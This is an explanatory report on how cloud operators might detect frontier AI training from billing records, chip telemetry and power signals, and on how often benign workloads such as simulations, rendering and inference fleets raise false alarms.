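# Benign large workloads that cloud operators can mistake for frontier AI training

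## What does a cloud operator see, and when is a flag a false alarm?

Cloud operators own data centres and rent out the computers inside them. Their largest customers rent thousands of accelerators at a time. Accelerators are chips, such as GPUs and TPUs, that carry out many calculations in parallel. AI developers use them to train models, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs are good. Climate scientists and film studios rent the same chips. Since about 2023, governments and researchers have asked whether operators could notice when a customer is carrying out frontier training, which is one of the largest training runs of its time for a general-purpose AI model. Operators that try will sometimes raise a false alarm by flagging a job that is not frontier training.

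Five kinds of large, ordinary workloads are the most likely causes of false alarms. Scientific simulation calculates how a physical system, such as the atmosphere or a protein, changes over time. Rendering turns descriptions of three-dimensional scenes into images for films or product design. Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs, and an inference fleet is a large group of machines that does this for many users at once. Synthetic data generation uses a model to produce text or images in bulk, often for training another model. In a hyperparameter sweep, engineers do many training runs with different settings to find which settings work best.

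### Why governments want providers to notice

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed that the United States make cloud companies verify the identity of customers who use very large amounts of computing power, much as banks verify account holders. One reason was safety. More computation typically produces a more capable model, and future models might help people mount cyberattacks or design biological weapons. A government that knows who is training at the largest scale can raise those risks with the developer early. The other reason was export control. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips remotely. Egan and Heim thought renting was easier to police than selling, because a provider can cut off access at any moment,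 while nobody can recall a chip that has left the country.

The proposers also wanted a threshold that would catch high-risk projects "while minimizing imposition on developers not engaged in frontier AI", so by their own standard, false alarms count against a threshold.

US policy has taken up the idea piecemeal. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained models above a set size, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The agency warned that supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider may require a licence if the supplier knows that the provider will train models for companies based in China or certain other countries,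 and that those models will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Suppliers may not "self-blind", meaning avoid learning the facts that would oblige them to apply. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the remote-access rule that BIS (2026) released in November is based on how much computing power a data centre provides and where the customer has its headquarters, so it does not depend on spotting training.

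*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of what cloud companies could do. Providers could secure their buildings and networks, cut off customers who break rules, keep records, and verify customers' reports. As record keepers, they would store information about who used which machines and for how long, and hand it over when the law requires. As verifiers, they would check customers' reports against their actual usage. If a developer declared that it had trained several small models and no large one, for example, the provider would compare that declaration with the developer's usage and refer any mismatch for investigation. False alarms arise mainly in verification, because keeping records requires no judgement about the job itself.

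### What the provider has on record

Heim and colleagues list the readings that could support such a judgement. Four matter most.

| Signal | Where the provider gets it | Typical pattern in frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented, and for how long | Billing records | Tens or hundreds of thousands of linked accelerators, for weeks or months |
| Utilization (how busy the chips are) | Software on each machine | High and fairly constant |
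| Power draw | Chips, machines, racks or the whole building | High, with a regular rise and fall |
| Traffic between machines | Network equipment | Heavy and patterned inside the cluster, little to or from the internet |

Cloud providers already collect most of these readings for commercial reasons. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and learned that companies often use such readings to understand and improve their service. The exception is "bare-metal" rental, where utilization is harder for the provider to read because the customer controls all the software on the machine.

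Individual chips also provide data about their own operation, called telemetry. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia chips supply once a second: how busy the processor and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out. Collecting these readings does not slow the customer's job, and none of them reveals the program, the data or the model.

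Cloud providers deliberately avoid keeping or inspecting a customer's code, data or model settings in normal operation, and their terms of service allow access only for purposes such as keeping the cluster running or obeying a legal order. The operator therefore has to infer what a job is doing without looking inside it.

Measuring the number format of a workload's calculations, meaning how many bits a chip uses for each number, would also help, though few providers do this for individual customers. Simulations commonly use 64 bits and AI work 16 or fewer, so counting calculations by format would separate many scientific jobs from AI. It would do little to separate training from inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that developers have trained large models in 8-bit formats, so low precision doesn't show that a model is only answering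 questions.

Operators can also use billing data to make a first estimate of a workload's size. Regulators measure training in operations, which are single calculations, usually one multiplication or addition. The estimate is the number of accelerators multiplied by the peak speed of each, the seconds of use, and the fraction of peak speed that the job achieves. For example, 10,000 accelerators that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, rented for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds), would perform 2.6 × 10^25 operations at full speed, or about 10^25 at 40% of full speed. Heim and colleagues call this total the customer's compute budget. It is only an upper limit on the size of any one job, because the customer could have used the same chips in the same month, for the same bill, to train one large model, train a dozen small ones in turn, or serve a finished model to the public.

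### One training step, and inference beside it

To choose between those possibilities, the operator needs a sign that only training produces. The best candidate comes from the repetition in training.

A training run consists of one short routine, the training step, which the machines repeat many thousands of times. It starts with a forward pass: the accelerators run a batch of examples through the model and measure how far its predictions miss. In the backward pass they work back through the model and calculate, for every weight, how a small change would alter the error. These numbers are the gradients. Each accelerator has so far handled only its share of the examples or of the model, so the chips now synchronize, which means they exchange partial results over the network. Last comes the update, in which a rule called the optimizer changes the weights. In the simplest version, with N accelerators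 that each hold a full copy of the model, the update is

w_new = w_old − η × (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_N) / N

where w is a weight, g_1 to g_N are the gradients that the accelerators computed for it, and η is a small number that sets how far each step moves. The sum explains a good deal about the power readings. No chip can finish the step until it has the contribution of every other chip, and so the whole group moves at the pace of its slowest member.

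Braga, Kemme and colleagues (2026), in *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning*, timed these phases on a server with four accelerators. For six language models of 0.3 to 8 billion weights, the forward pass took about 29–34% of the time, the backward pass 58–65%, and synchronization and the update together 3–11%. The two-to-one ratio of backward to forward time is consistent with Rahman and Tajdari's figure of roughly twice as many operations for the backward pass. Synchronization may take a larger share of a frontier run, because tens of thousands of chips spread through a building exchange data far less easily than four in one server.

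Chips draw more power when calculating than when waiting for the network, so in a large run, power draw rises and falls together across the whole cluster. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) puts this rhythm, called the cadence, at about one cycle a second. It drifts as chips heat up or network links clog. Ordinary cloud computing has no similar rhythm because, as *EasyRider* (2026) explains, a conventional data centre runs millions of tiny unrelated jobs whose total power draw changes slowly over minutes or hours.

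The evidence for the rhythm comes from both measurements and simulations. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) includes recordings from eight machines that were training a model with 70 billion weights. Their power follows a square wave, with regular drops on all eight at once, though a frontier cluster has far more machines. Accounts of the drop's depth differ widely, so an operator who expects one depth could easily see another. Kimpson and colleagues' simulated data centres show a drop of around 30% of the peak, while *EasyRider* cites large clusters that shed 80–95% of their load in a fraction of a second.

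Inference runs only the forward pass, so it computes no gradients and leaves the weights unchanged. With a language model it has two phases, described in *The Cost of Context* (2026). During prefill, the accelerator reads the whole prompt at once and is limited by how fast it can calculate. During decode, it writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and spends most of its time fetching weights and stored intermediate results from memory. Prefill is therefore short and draws high power, while the longer decode phase draws less. The difference in power is smaller than this suggests. *The Cost of Context* concerns energy, but *HAWK* (2026), a study of how to split the two phases between different chips, compared the phases directly and found that power draw does not closely follow how efficiently the chip is computing.

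The software behind a busy inference service adds new requests to the batch and removes finished ones at every step. Kimpson and colleagues therefore model inference as power that fluctuates without a fixed rhythm, plus brief pulses whenever a new prompt arrives. They deliberately chose large fluctuations, so simulated inference power varies more than training power in the frequency range where they look for training, and training stands out in their simulations because its fluctuations are regular.

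The cadence is an indirect sign. Unlike the other activity, training changes the weights, but operators can barely observe this. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that watching for changes to the weights in memory was not yet possible. Laboratory equipment can detect the update. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power supply of a single accelerator, took ten million readings a second, and found training especially recognizable by the optimizer's update. A provider's ordinary meters are far coarser and can register the cadence but hardly the weight update.

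### Three ways for an honest job to raise a flag

Much of this research concerns operators or customers who conceal what they are doing, but an honest customer's job can produce the same readings. Whether the resulting flag is false depends on what the flag is meant to detect. Rahman and Tajdari designed their detector to determine whether a chip is training any model at all. Kimpson and colleagues state that their meter detects a periodic schedule, not training as such. A regulator has a narrower question than either, which is whether the customer is carrying out frontier training.

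Some flagged jobs involve no training. A weather service might run a climate simulation on several thousand accelerators for six weeks. The chips would stay busy, draw high power and exchange results after every simulated time step. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) names climate simulation, molecular dynamics and financial modelling as work that operators cannot distinguish from AI training by power monitoring alone. Inference fleets and rendering farms can also be mistaken for training.

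A flag can also be a false alarm when the job really is training, but far from the frontier. For example, a hospital group might train a model to find fractures on X-rays, using 64 accelerators over a weekend. A detector that recognizes training from the power pattern would be correct, but the run is thousands of times smaller than the ones that worry governments, and the bill is enough to show that. The bill would not be enough if a company trained a specialized model, such as one for weather forecasting, on thousands of chips for a month. The operator would then have to know whether the model is general-purpose, which neither the bill nor the power meter shows.

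Many separate jobs can also add up to something that looks like one run. For example, if 300 research groups share a university's cloud account and each trains its own small models, the account's combined operations over a year could match those of a very large training run, even though no group uses more than a tiny share of the total. A hyperparameter sweep creates the same problem inside a single company. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which is about treaties between states, recommends assuming that the jobs of different cloud customers may all belong to one coordinated actor, since a state could divide a forbidden run among them. That assumption is sensible for an inspector who suspects a government, but a cloud company that applied it to its everyday customers would combine unrelated workloads and could flag honest customers by mistake.

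Researchers usually publish a detector's false-alarm rate, which is the share of jobs or time windows without training that it flags as training. This rate covers mistakes like the one about the climate simulation but leaves out the other two, so a provider's detector could have a false-alarm rate of zero and still flag the hospital and the university. Kimpson and colleagues go some way beyond this measure, because their simulated data centre without a dominant training run still has four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset) in the background, which together account for a tenth of the peak power.

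## Which ordinary jobs are as large as a frontier training run?

An operator could ignore the rhythm of the power draw and look only at how many chips a customer used, for how long and how hard. It would then need a figure for the size of frontier training to decide which jobs to flag. The usual figure is 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110. In the records of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, the first model above that size was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. By its estimates, the largest known run produced xAI's Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10^26 operations.

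Other leading models used less computation. On 5 December 2026, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relayed a statement by the AI developer Anthropic that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 operations, and many used considerably less. Vladimir Nesov replied on the same forum, LessWrong, that the statement covers most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, so its largest may have used more. A threshold of 10^26 would therefore miss some frontier runs in 2026, and a lower one would catch more benign workloads.

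### Counting operations

Written out, the estimate from billing records is

operations = chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds

where utilization means the fraction of peak speed that the job achieves. Take 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second each, which is roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, on 16-bit numbers. Together they can perform 10^20 operations a second, and at full speed they would reach 10^26 in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. No real run goes at full speed. At 35% utilization the same chips need 33 days.

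Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. Those inputs give 1.6 × 10^26 operations, so the customer would reach the threshold in about 57 days.

Because the formula multiplies the number of chips by time, a customer can make up for fewer chips by running them longer. At 35% utilization, 10,000 chips reach 10^26 operations in eleven months, and a million chips reach it in a little over three days. An operator therefore can't judge the size of a job well from the number of chips or the length of the rental alone.

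Cost is a useful check on whether an ordinary job could be this large. At 35% utilization, 10^26 operations take about 79 million H100-hours. *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* (Sochat and Milroy, 2025) reports that Amazon's p5.48xlarge machine, which holds eight H100s, cost $31.46 an hour when reserved in advance. At that price the run would cost about $310 million, far beyond the budget of a university department or a weather service.

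### Why billing records overstate the work

Providers charge for machines whether or not the chips in them are working. Sochat and Milroy mention researchers who paid $4,000 while waiting for machines that the cloud never supplied. Long contracts create larger gaps between the time customers pay for and the time they use. Reserving a machine usually means committing to one or three years, while a scientist might need a cluster for a big simulation a few times a month. Chips can also sit idle during a job. In *Minos*, Jain, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the power draw of LSMS, a materials-physics program, and found the accelerator near idle most of the time, because the program uses it for only one step of the calculation and does the rest on ordinary processors.

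Even a busy chip rarely comes close to its peak speed, and how close it gets depends on the kind of work. Supercomputer benchmarks show how wide the range is. Linpack, which solves a huge set of equations, suits the hardware well. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that the Chinese supercomputer LineShine ran it at 2.198 exaflops (an exaflop is 10^18 operations a second), or 80% of its theoretical peak. On HPCG, a benchmark closer to data-heavy scientific programs, the same machine reached 0.022 exaflops, less than 1% of its peak, because processors running such programs spend most of their time waiting for data.

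Real simulations fall between the two. A Chinese team won the 2026 Gordon Bell Prize, the main award in supercomputing, for calculating the chemistry of the metal cluster that some microbes use to turn nitrogen into ammonia. The calculation sustained 58.9% of peak on LineShine, which is unusually good (Zhao, 2026, *祝贺！十人中国超算团队摘下2026年戈登·贝尔奖*). *Cosmological Hydrodynamics at Exascale* (Frontiere, Emberson and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of the growth of galaxies that achieved between 26.5% and 28% of peak on Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee.

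An operator could misjudge the same cosmology run by using the wrong measure of utilization. The program spent 91% of its running time on the accelerators, so a monitor that records whether a chip is busy would have shown about 90%. But such a monitor counts a chip as busy even if most of its arithmetic circuits are idle. An operator who put 91% into the formula instead of 28% would overstate the job's size more than threefold.

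Ignoring number formats causes a larger error. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and memory traffic, so a chip can process many more of them each second. El Capitan, the fastest American supercomputer, runs the Linpack benchmark in 64-bit numbers at 1.809 exaflops. On a version that does most of the work in shorter numbers and then corrects the result, it reaches 16.7 exaflops, about nine times as much. An operator who assumed the faster speed for every customer would overestimate the computation in any simulation that needs 64-bit accuracy.

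Frontiere and colleagues measured a sustained 0.42 exaflops, mostly in 32-bit numbers, during a 196-hour run on Frontier, so the run performed about 3 × 10^23 operations. Frontier reaches 11.4 exaflops on the mixed-precision benchmark. An operator who multiplied that speed by 196 hours would get 8 × 10^24 operations, about 27 times too many.

The estimate can be too low for developers who train in 8-bit formats, as some do, because an H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. A provider that wants an upper bound has to use the chip's speed in the shortest format it supports, which overstates everyone else's computation even more.

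Heim and colleagues suggest replacing assumed figures with measurements where possible. Accelerators have built-in counters that record how many instructions they execute. A provider could also estimate computation from memory traffic or power draw, though power does not rise in proportion to work. These measurements account for idle time and low speed, but like the bill, they combine all of a customer's jobs.

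### How large the ordinary jobs are

The biggest scientific simulations use as many chips as a frontier training run did a year or two ago, but for much less time. Jain and colleagues put the three largest American research machines, Aurora, El Capitan and Frontier, at 37,000 to 64,000 accelerators each. At its Linpack speed of 1.353 exaflops, Frontier would have to run nonstop for more than two years to perform 10^26 operations, and El Capitan would need about 21 months. Even at its mixed-precision speed, El Capitan would take 69 days. Researchers get such machines for hours or days at a time. The cosmology run, which followed four trillion particles, used 9,000 of Frontier's 9,408 nodes (a node is one computer, here with four accelerators) for just over a week. It was more than ten times larger than any earlier simulation of its kind, yet it came to about 0.3% of 10^26 operations. *Using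 Exascale Computing to Explain the Delicate Balance of Nuclear Forces* (2025) describes work that had all of El Capitan for six hours, enough for at most 6 × 10^22 operations at the machine's peak speed of 2.79 exaflops.

Simulations in the commercial cloud have been smaller still. In November 2019, researchers at IceCube, a neutrino observatory at the South Pole, tried to rent every GPU that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had for sale worldwide at once. They got about 51,500 and kept them for roughly two hours, according to Zverina's announcement for the university. If each chip performed 10^13 operations a second, a generous estimate for GPUs of the time, the total was under 4 × 10^21. *Expanding IceCube GPU computing into the Clouds* (Sfiligoi, Wolter and colleagues, 2021) describes a later project that rented GPUs for two weeks and got 3.1 exaflop-hours of 32-bit computing, or 1.1 × 10^22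 operations, for about $58,000. At that rate, 10^26 operations would cost more than $500 million.

An acceptance test on a very large AI cluster could also use as much computation as a frontier training run. Before a buyer takes over a new cluster, engineers run demanding programs on all its chips at once to find faulty parts. Published benchmark runs are the nearest equivalent. According to *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (2026), engineers ran the 64-bit Linpack test on 9,234 of Aurora's nodes, with six accelerators each, and the machine reached 11.64 exaflops in a separate mixed-precision test. A full day at the mixed-precision speed would come to 10^24 operations, or 1% of the 10^26 threshold. A new, faster AI cluster with 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would perform up to 2.6 × 10^25 operations in a three-day test, and one with a million such chips could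 pass 10^26 in 28 hours. If a test were flagged, the operator could easily explain it, because it usually knows when its own buildings are under test.

A 100-minute film has 144,000 frames. If each frame takes ten chip-hours to render, and the studio renders the whole film five times while the director makes changes, the film would take roughly 7.2 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for a month. Graphics chips perform around 10^14 32-bit operations a second, so rendering the film would take at most 2.6 × 10^24 operations. A studio would have to make about 40 such films to reach 10^26.

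Batch generation, in which a model writes a large quantity of text that nobody is waiting for, can come closer. Producing one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for every weight the model uses. Ten trillion tokens from a model that uses 100 billion weights would therefore take about 2 × 10^24 operations. Memory speed limits text generation, so suppose the chips run at 10% of their peak speed. The job would then occupy 10,000 H100s for 23 days, and an estimate from billing records that assumed full speed would be 2 × 10^25 operations, ten times the actual number. With a model ten times larger, the job would need 100,000 H100s for the same 23 days, and the estimate would be 2 × 10^26. That is as large as a frontier training run, but the job would involve no training and only 2 × 10^25 operations.

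Inference fleets are much larger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing capacity at about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (plausible range 1.25 to 2.19 million). About half of the company's computing in 2025 went to inference and the rest to research and training. Half of the year-end capacity is about 870,000 H100-equivalents. At 10^15 operations a second each and 35% utilization, they would perform 10^26 operations in less than four days. Inference probably achieves less than 35%, for the reason just given, but even at 10% they would need about 13 days.

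That estimate is coarse, but an error of a factor of five in either direction would not change the result. Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from each chip's peak 8-bit speed, according to its *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). The number therefore measures capacity, not work done, and chips with the same 8-bit speed can differ in other formats. OpenAI also rents from several companies, including Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and no single provider sees the whole fleet. The table compares the jobs with a training run of 10^26 operations.

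| Job | Chips | Duration | Operations | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IceCube cloud burst, 2019 | 51,500 | about 2 hours | under 4 × 10^21 | Zverina; chip speed assumed |
| IceCube cloud project, 2021 | varied | 2 weeks | 1.1 × 10^22 | Sfiligoi and colleagues |
| Nuclear physics on El Capitan | about 44,000 | 6 hours | at most 6 × 10^22 | *Using Exascale Computing to Explain the Delicate Balance of Nuclear Forces* |
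| Cosmology on Frontier | 36,000 | 196 hours | 3 × 10^23 | Frontiere and colleagues |
| Mixed-precision benchmark on Aurora | up to about 64,000 | 1 day (assumed) | 10^24 | *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* |
| Ten trillion generated tokens | 10,000 | 23 days | 2 × 10^24 | Worked example |
| Rendering one film | 10,000 | 30 days | at most 2.6 × 10^24 | Worked example |
| Training run at the threshold | 100,000 | 33 days | 10^26 | Formula, at 35% utilization |
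| OpenAI's inference fleet, end of 2025 | about 870,000 | 30 days | 8 × 10^26 | Epoch AI; 35% utilization assumed |

### What scale alone would catch

Flagging every customer with more than 30,000 chips would catch most of the jobs in the table, including the two-hour IceCube burst. Heim and colleagues propose a better rule, which is to look for tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast shared network and then check whether the customer had them long enough for a large training run. The IceCube burst fails the network test because its chips were scattered over many data centres and three companies. The supercomputer jobs pass that test but end too soon. If the operator counts operations and sets the limit at 10^26, it wrongly flags only the inference fleet.

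Much smaller fleets would also reach 10^26 operations, because a public service can run indefinitely. At 35% utilization, 110,000 H100s reach that total in a month and about 9,000 reach it in a year. The operator therefore has to choose a period over which to count operations, and the longer the period, the more ordinary services it will flag.

The largest fleets belong mostly to companies that also train frontier models. If OpenAI's account were flagged, Microsoft would already know what kind of customer it was, but would have to work out which of OpenAI's many jobs had triggered the flag. It is harder to tell whether other customers are training frontier models. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. That leaves at least six million H100-equivalents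 with everyone else, enough for about fifty services of 110,000 chips each. Some of that capacity belongs to Google and Meta, which use it for products such as search and advertising or rent it out.

A simulation could also appear to cross the threshold. Zhao (2026) reports in *国家超算互联网助两项成果夺冠入围2026年戈登·贝尔奖* that a Chinese company ran a global weather model on 24,576 accelerators of a 100,000-chip AI cluster. At a resolution of 1.5 kilometres, it simulated up to 205.7 days of weather per day of computing. If a climate institute used such a program to simulate 30 years at that speed, the job would take 53 days. On chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, a billing estimate that assumed full speed would come to 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The actual work would be a small fraction of that, because weather models, like HPCG, spend much of their time waiting for memory. An operator who relied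 on the bill could therefore raise a false alarm even if the customer hid nothing.

Faster chips will make a fixed threshold easier to cross. If chips become three times as fast, a service that now needs 9,000 of them to pass 10^26 operations in a year will need only about 3,000. The total supply of computing capacity is also growing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in frontier training has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and a regulator could raise the threshold to keep pace. That would exclude the mid-sized services, but not the fleets of the largest developers. OpenAI's total capacity roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so a fleet like OpenAI's would still perform as many operations as a frontier run within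 days.

Lowering the threshold to catch the smaller frontier models that Anthropic describes would have the opposite effect. A fleet of 11,000 H100s would exceed a threshold of 10^25 operations in a month, as would the billing estimate for the smaller of the two batch-generation jobs above. The inflated estimate for the cosmology run, 8 × 10^24, would fall just short.

Newer hardware also widens the gap between the estimated and actual computation in simulations. Frontier, which entered service in 2022, runs the mixed-precision benchmark 8.4 times as fast as ordinary Linpack. The ratio is 24.4 for CHIE-4, which the Japanese company SoftBank built from Nvidia's B200 chips, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2025). Chip makers design such products for AI and devote comparatively little silicon to 64-bit arithmetic. Sochat and Milroy expect that scientists who cannot get suitable machines will run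 their programs on this hardware anyway. If they do, an operator that applies the AI speed to every customer will overstate the computation in 64-bit simulations by a factor of twenty or more, even before accounting for idle time.

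## How often do current detectors flag the wrong job?

Counting operations can tell an operator that a job is large, but not whether it is training. Researchers have therefore built classifiers, programs that learn from labelled recordings of jobs how to categorize new ones. The headline result is usually accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly. An operator also needs to know the false-alarm rate and to account for how rare frontier training is.

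### The 95% figure from MIT

Early work used data from a supercomputer at MIT. Samsi, Weiss and colleagues (2021) released logs of its jobs' use of processors, memory and file storage in *The MIT Supercloud Dataset*. For *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran 3,430 jobs themselves on nodes with two Nvidia GPUs each and labeled each job with the neural network it was training. The jobs covered 26 variants of ten well-known networks, such as ResNet for images and BERT for text. The challenge was to identify the variant from about a minute of GPU readings.

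One of Tang and colleagues' classifiers was a random forest, a method that several later studies also use. It has hundreds of decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions about the readings, and the trees vote on the answer. The forest identified the right variant 82% of the time from the first minute of a job and 93% from a minute in the middle. Tang and colleagues suspected that jobs look alike at the start because they all begin by loading data.

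Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, used data from the whole job instead of a single minute. They cut each recording into 100 or 1,000 slices, took the average or the spread of every reading in each slice, and achieved over 95% accuracy.

Heim and colleagues cited the 95% figure in 2024 as a sign that cloud providers could classify workloads. They also warned that it might not hold in a working data centre, because researchers had mostly created the examples themselves, with more uniform software and data than real customers use, and had tested few kinds of hardware at few scales. They added that even a 5% error rate might be too high, given what could happen if a provider wrongly reported a customer to a regulator.

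The MIT work could not measure false alarms because all 3,430 labelled jobs were training jobs, with no simulations, rendering jobs or inference services among them. The classifier's errors were in naming the wrong network. Rahman and Tajdari later cited the challenge as evidence that classifiers can distinguish machine learning from other computing, but the labelled jobs could not have tested that.

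The 95% figure may also be too high. Many jobs used several GPUs, and Weiss and colleagues treated each GPU's readings as a separate recording, for a total of 19,481. They split these into training and test sets without keeping each job's recordings together. The test set therefore probably included jobs the classifier had already seen, which would make the test easier because GPUs that share a job behave much alike.

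### Telemetry from nine kinds of chip

Rahman and Tajdari reported a false-alarm rate in a June 2026 study. They carried out 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200 data-centre chip, and recorded the nine telemetry signals once a second. Their software splits each recording into 30-second windows that start every 15 seconds, and calculates 166 numbers from each window. Some are simple averages and ranges. Others measure how closely a signal resembles itself a few seconds earlier, or whether memory use climbs and then levels off.

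Two random forests then work in sequence. The first uses all the numbers to decide whether the job is AI. If it is, the second uses only the shape and rhythm of the signals to decide whether the job is training or inference. Rahman and Tajdari withheld absolute power and memory levels from the second forest so that it would not simply learn how much power a particular chip or model draws.

The researchers divided the runs into five groups, let the classifier learn from four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until every group had been tested. All windows from one run stayed in the same group, which avoids the weakness in the MIT test. The classifier sorted 98.2% of windows correctly. It flagged 98.9% of the windows that contained training and 3.06% of those that did not.

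The windows without training came from 537 runs:

| Kind of job | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inference with language models | 264 | Models from TinyLlama to DeepSeek-V3 |
| Inference with image classifiers | 49 | |
| Other inference | 39 | Transcribing speech, generating images |
| Scientific computing | 65 | Fourier transforms, simulations of bodies attracting one another |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 36 | |
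| Rendering and video processing | 36 | Scenes in Blender, a 3D graphics program |
| Idle GPU | 34 | |
| Miscellaneous | 14 | |

The other 867 runs were training, and Rahman and Tajdari had disguised 421 of them. The 98.2% accuracy covers both disguised and undisguised runs. The false-alarm rate covers only the 537 runs in the table, none of which were disguised, so it matters most to honest customers.

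The classifier did better on undisguised jobs alone, correctly identifying every new run after learning from all nine GPU models. When Rahman and Tajdari left one GPU model out of the examples and tested on that model, accuracy was still at least 99.4%. These results are hard to reconcile with the 3.06% false-alarm rate, since a classifier that is always right about undisguised jobs raises no false alarms. That rate comes from nearly the whole collection, including disguised training jobs, and learning from those may have led the classifier to flag some genuine inference.

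Accuracy also fell when the programs were new. Rahman and Tajdari repeatedly trained the classifier on all but one of the undisguised programs and tested it on the one left out, with an average accuracy of 97.6%. This test comes closest to an operator's situation, because customers constantly bring programs the operator has never recorded. The 2.4% error rate includes missed training as well as false alarms, so it isn't a second false-alarm rate, but it suggests that an error rate of 2–3% is realistic for now.

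Even that may be optimistic, because the benign jobs were small and short. Each ran on a single machine with at most eight GPUs, for about three minutes on average. A Fourier transform on one machine has little in common with a climate simulation that runs for weeks on thousands of accelerators and exchanges data across a building. Rahman and Tajdari list several missing kinds of work, including inference for many users at once, data-processing pipelines and predictive analytics. They tested only Nvidia chips released since 2020, although large operators also use Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and chips from AMD and Huawei.

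The false-alarm rate is also based on fewer than 60 distinct benign programs, which were repeated to make up the 537 benign runs. There were 40 inference programs and either 16 or 19 others, as different parts of the paper give different counts.

### A current probe on a single chip

In September 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp published a test that does not rely on the chip's own telemetry. They clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. They recorded 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, each ten times during inference and ten times during each of three kinds of training, for a total of 170 inference and 510 training recordings. The other 250 recordings covered an idle chip and 24 small non-AI tasks, such as sorting numbers, copying memory and multiplying matrices.

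Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier also uses two random forests in sequence, the first to separate AI from other work and the second to separate training from inference. It looks mainly at how the current's fluctuations divide between low and high frequencies. Tested on language models it had not learned from, it sorted 97% of recordings correctly into training, inference and non-AI work, while answering "training" every time would have scored 55%. Accuracy was still about 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, so the classifier does not depend on the probe's extreme speed.

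At 97% accuracy, about 30 of the 930 answers were wrong. A wrong answer is a false alarm only if it labels a recording without training as training, so missed training doesn't count, and neither does mistaking inference for a non-AI task. If all 30 errors had been false alarms, the false alarm rate would have been about 7% of the 420 recordings without training, so the actual rate is between zero and about 7%.

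This study tested a narrower range of benign jobs than Rahman and Tajdari did. The non-AI tasks were single operations running in a loop, whereas a real simulation or renderer alternates between many operations. The inference recordings contained only prefill-style passes, so the study did not test the classifier on decode, which is a large part of what an inference fleet does.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, ran Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on new recordings, made from an H200 with a similar probe. On honest prefill, one classifier flagged 2.4% of the windows and the other flagged 100%.

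Kimpson also retrained the same design on his own chip and included recordings of the honest inference in the training data, which makes this about the easiest test a classifier can face. He then used it to monitor the current continuously, counting an alarm only when it flagged three of five consecutive windows. It raised three alarms during 28 minutes of honest decode, or 6.3 an hour. The true rate is uncertain because the test was so short, and Kimpson puts its upper bound at about 16 an hour. The classifier raised no alarms in more than eight hours of idling or in 57 minutes of non-AI work.

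Although the classifier was in alarm for only 1% of the decode time, a provider that watched 1,000 such chips separately would receive about 6,300 false alarms an hour. It would need a way to combine alarms from many chips before anyone could investigate them.

### Most flags are wrong when frontier training is rare

Neither study's headline figures show how many flags would be right in a real data centre. That depends on the base rate, or how common frontier training is among all the jobs examined. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) explains this problem for software that detects computer break-ins. He begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 who are ill test positive, but so do about 10,000 healthy people. Someone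 who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

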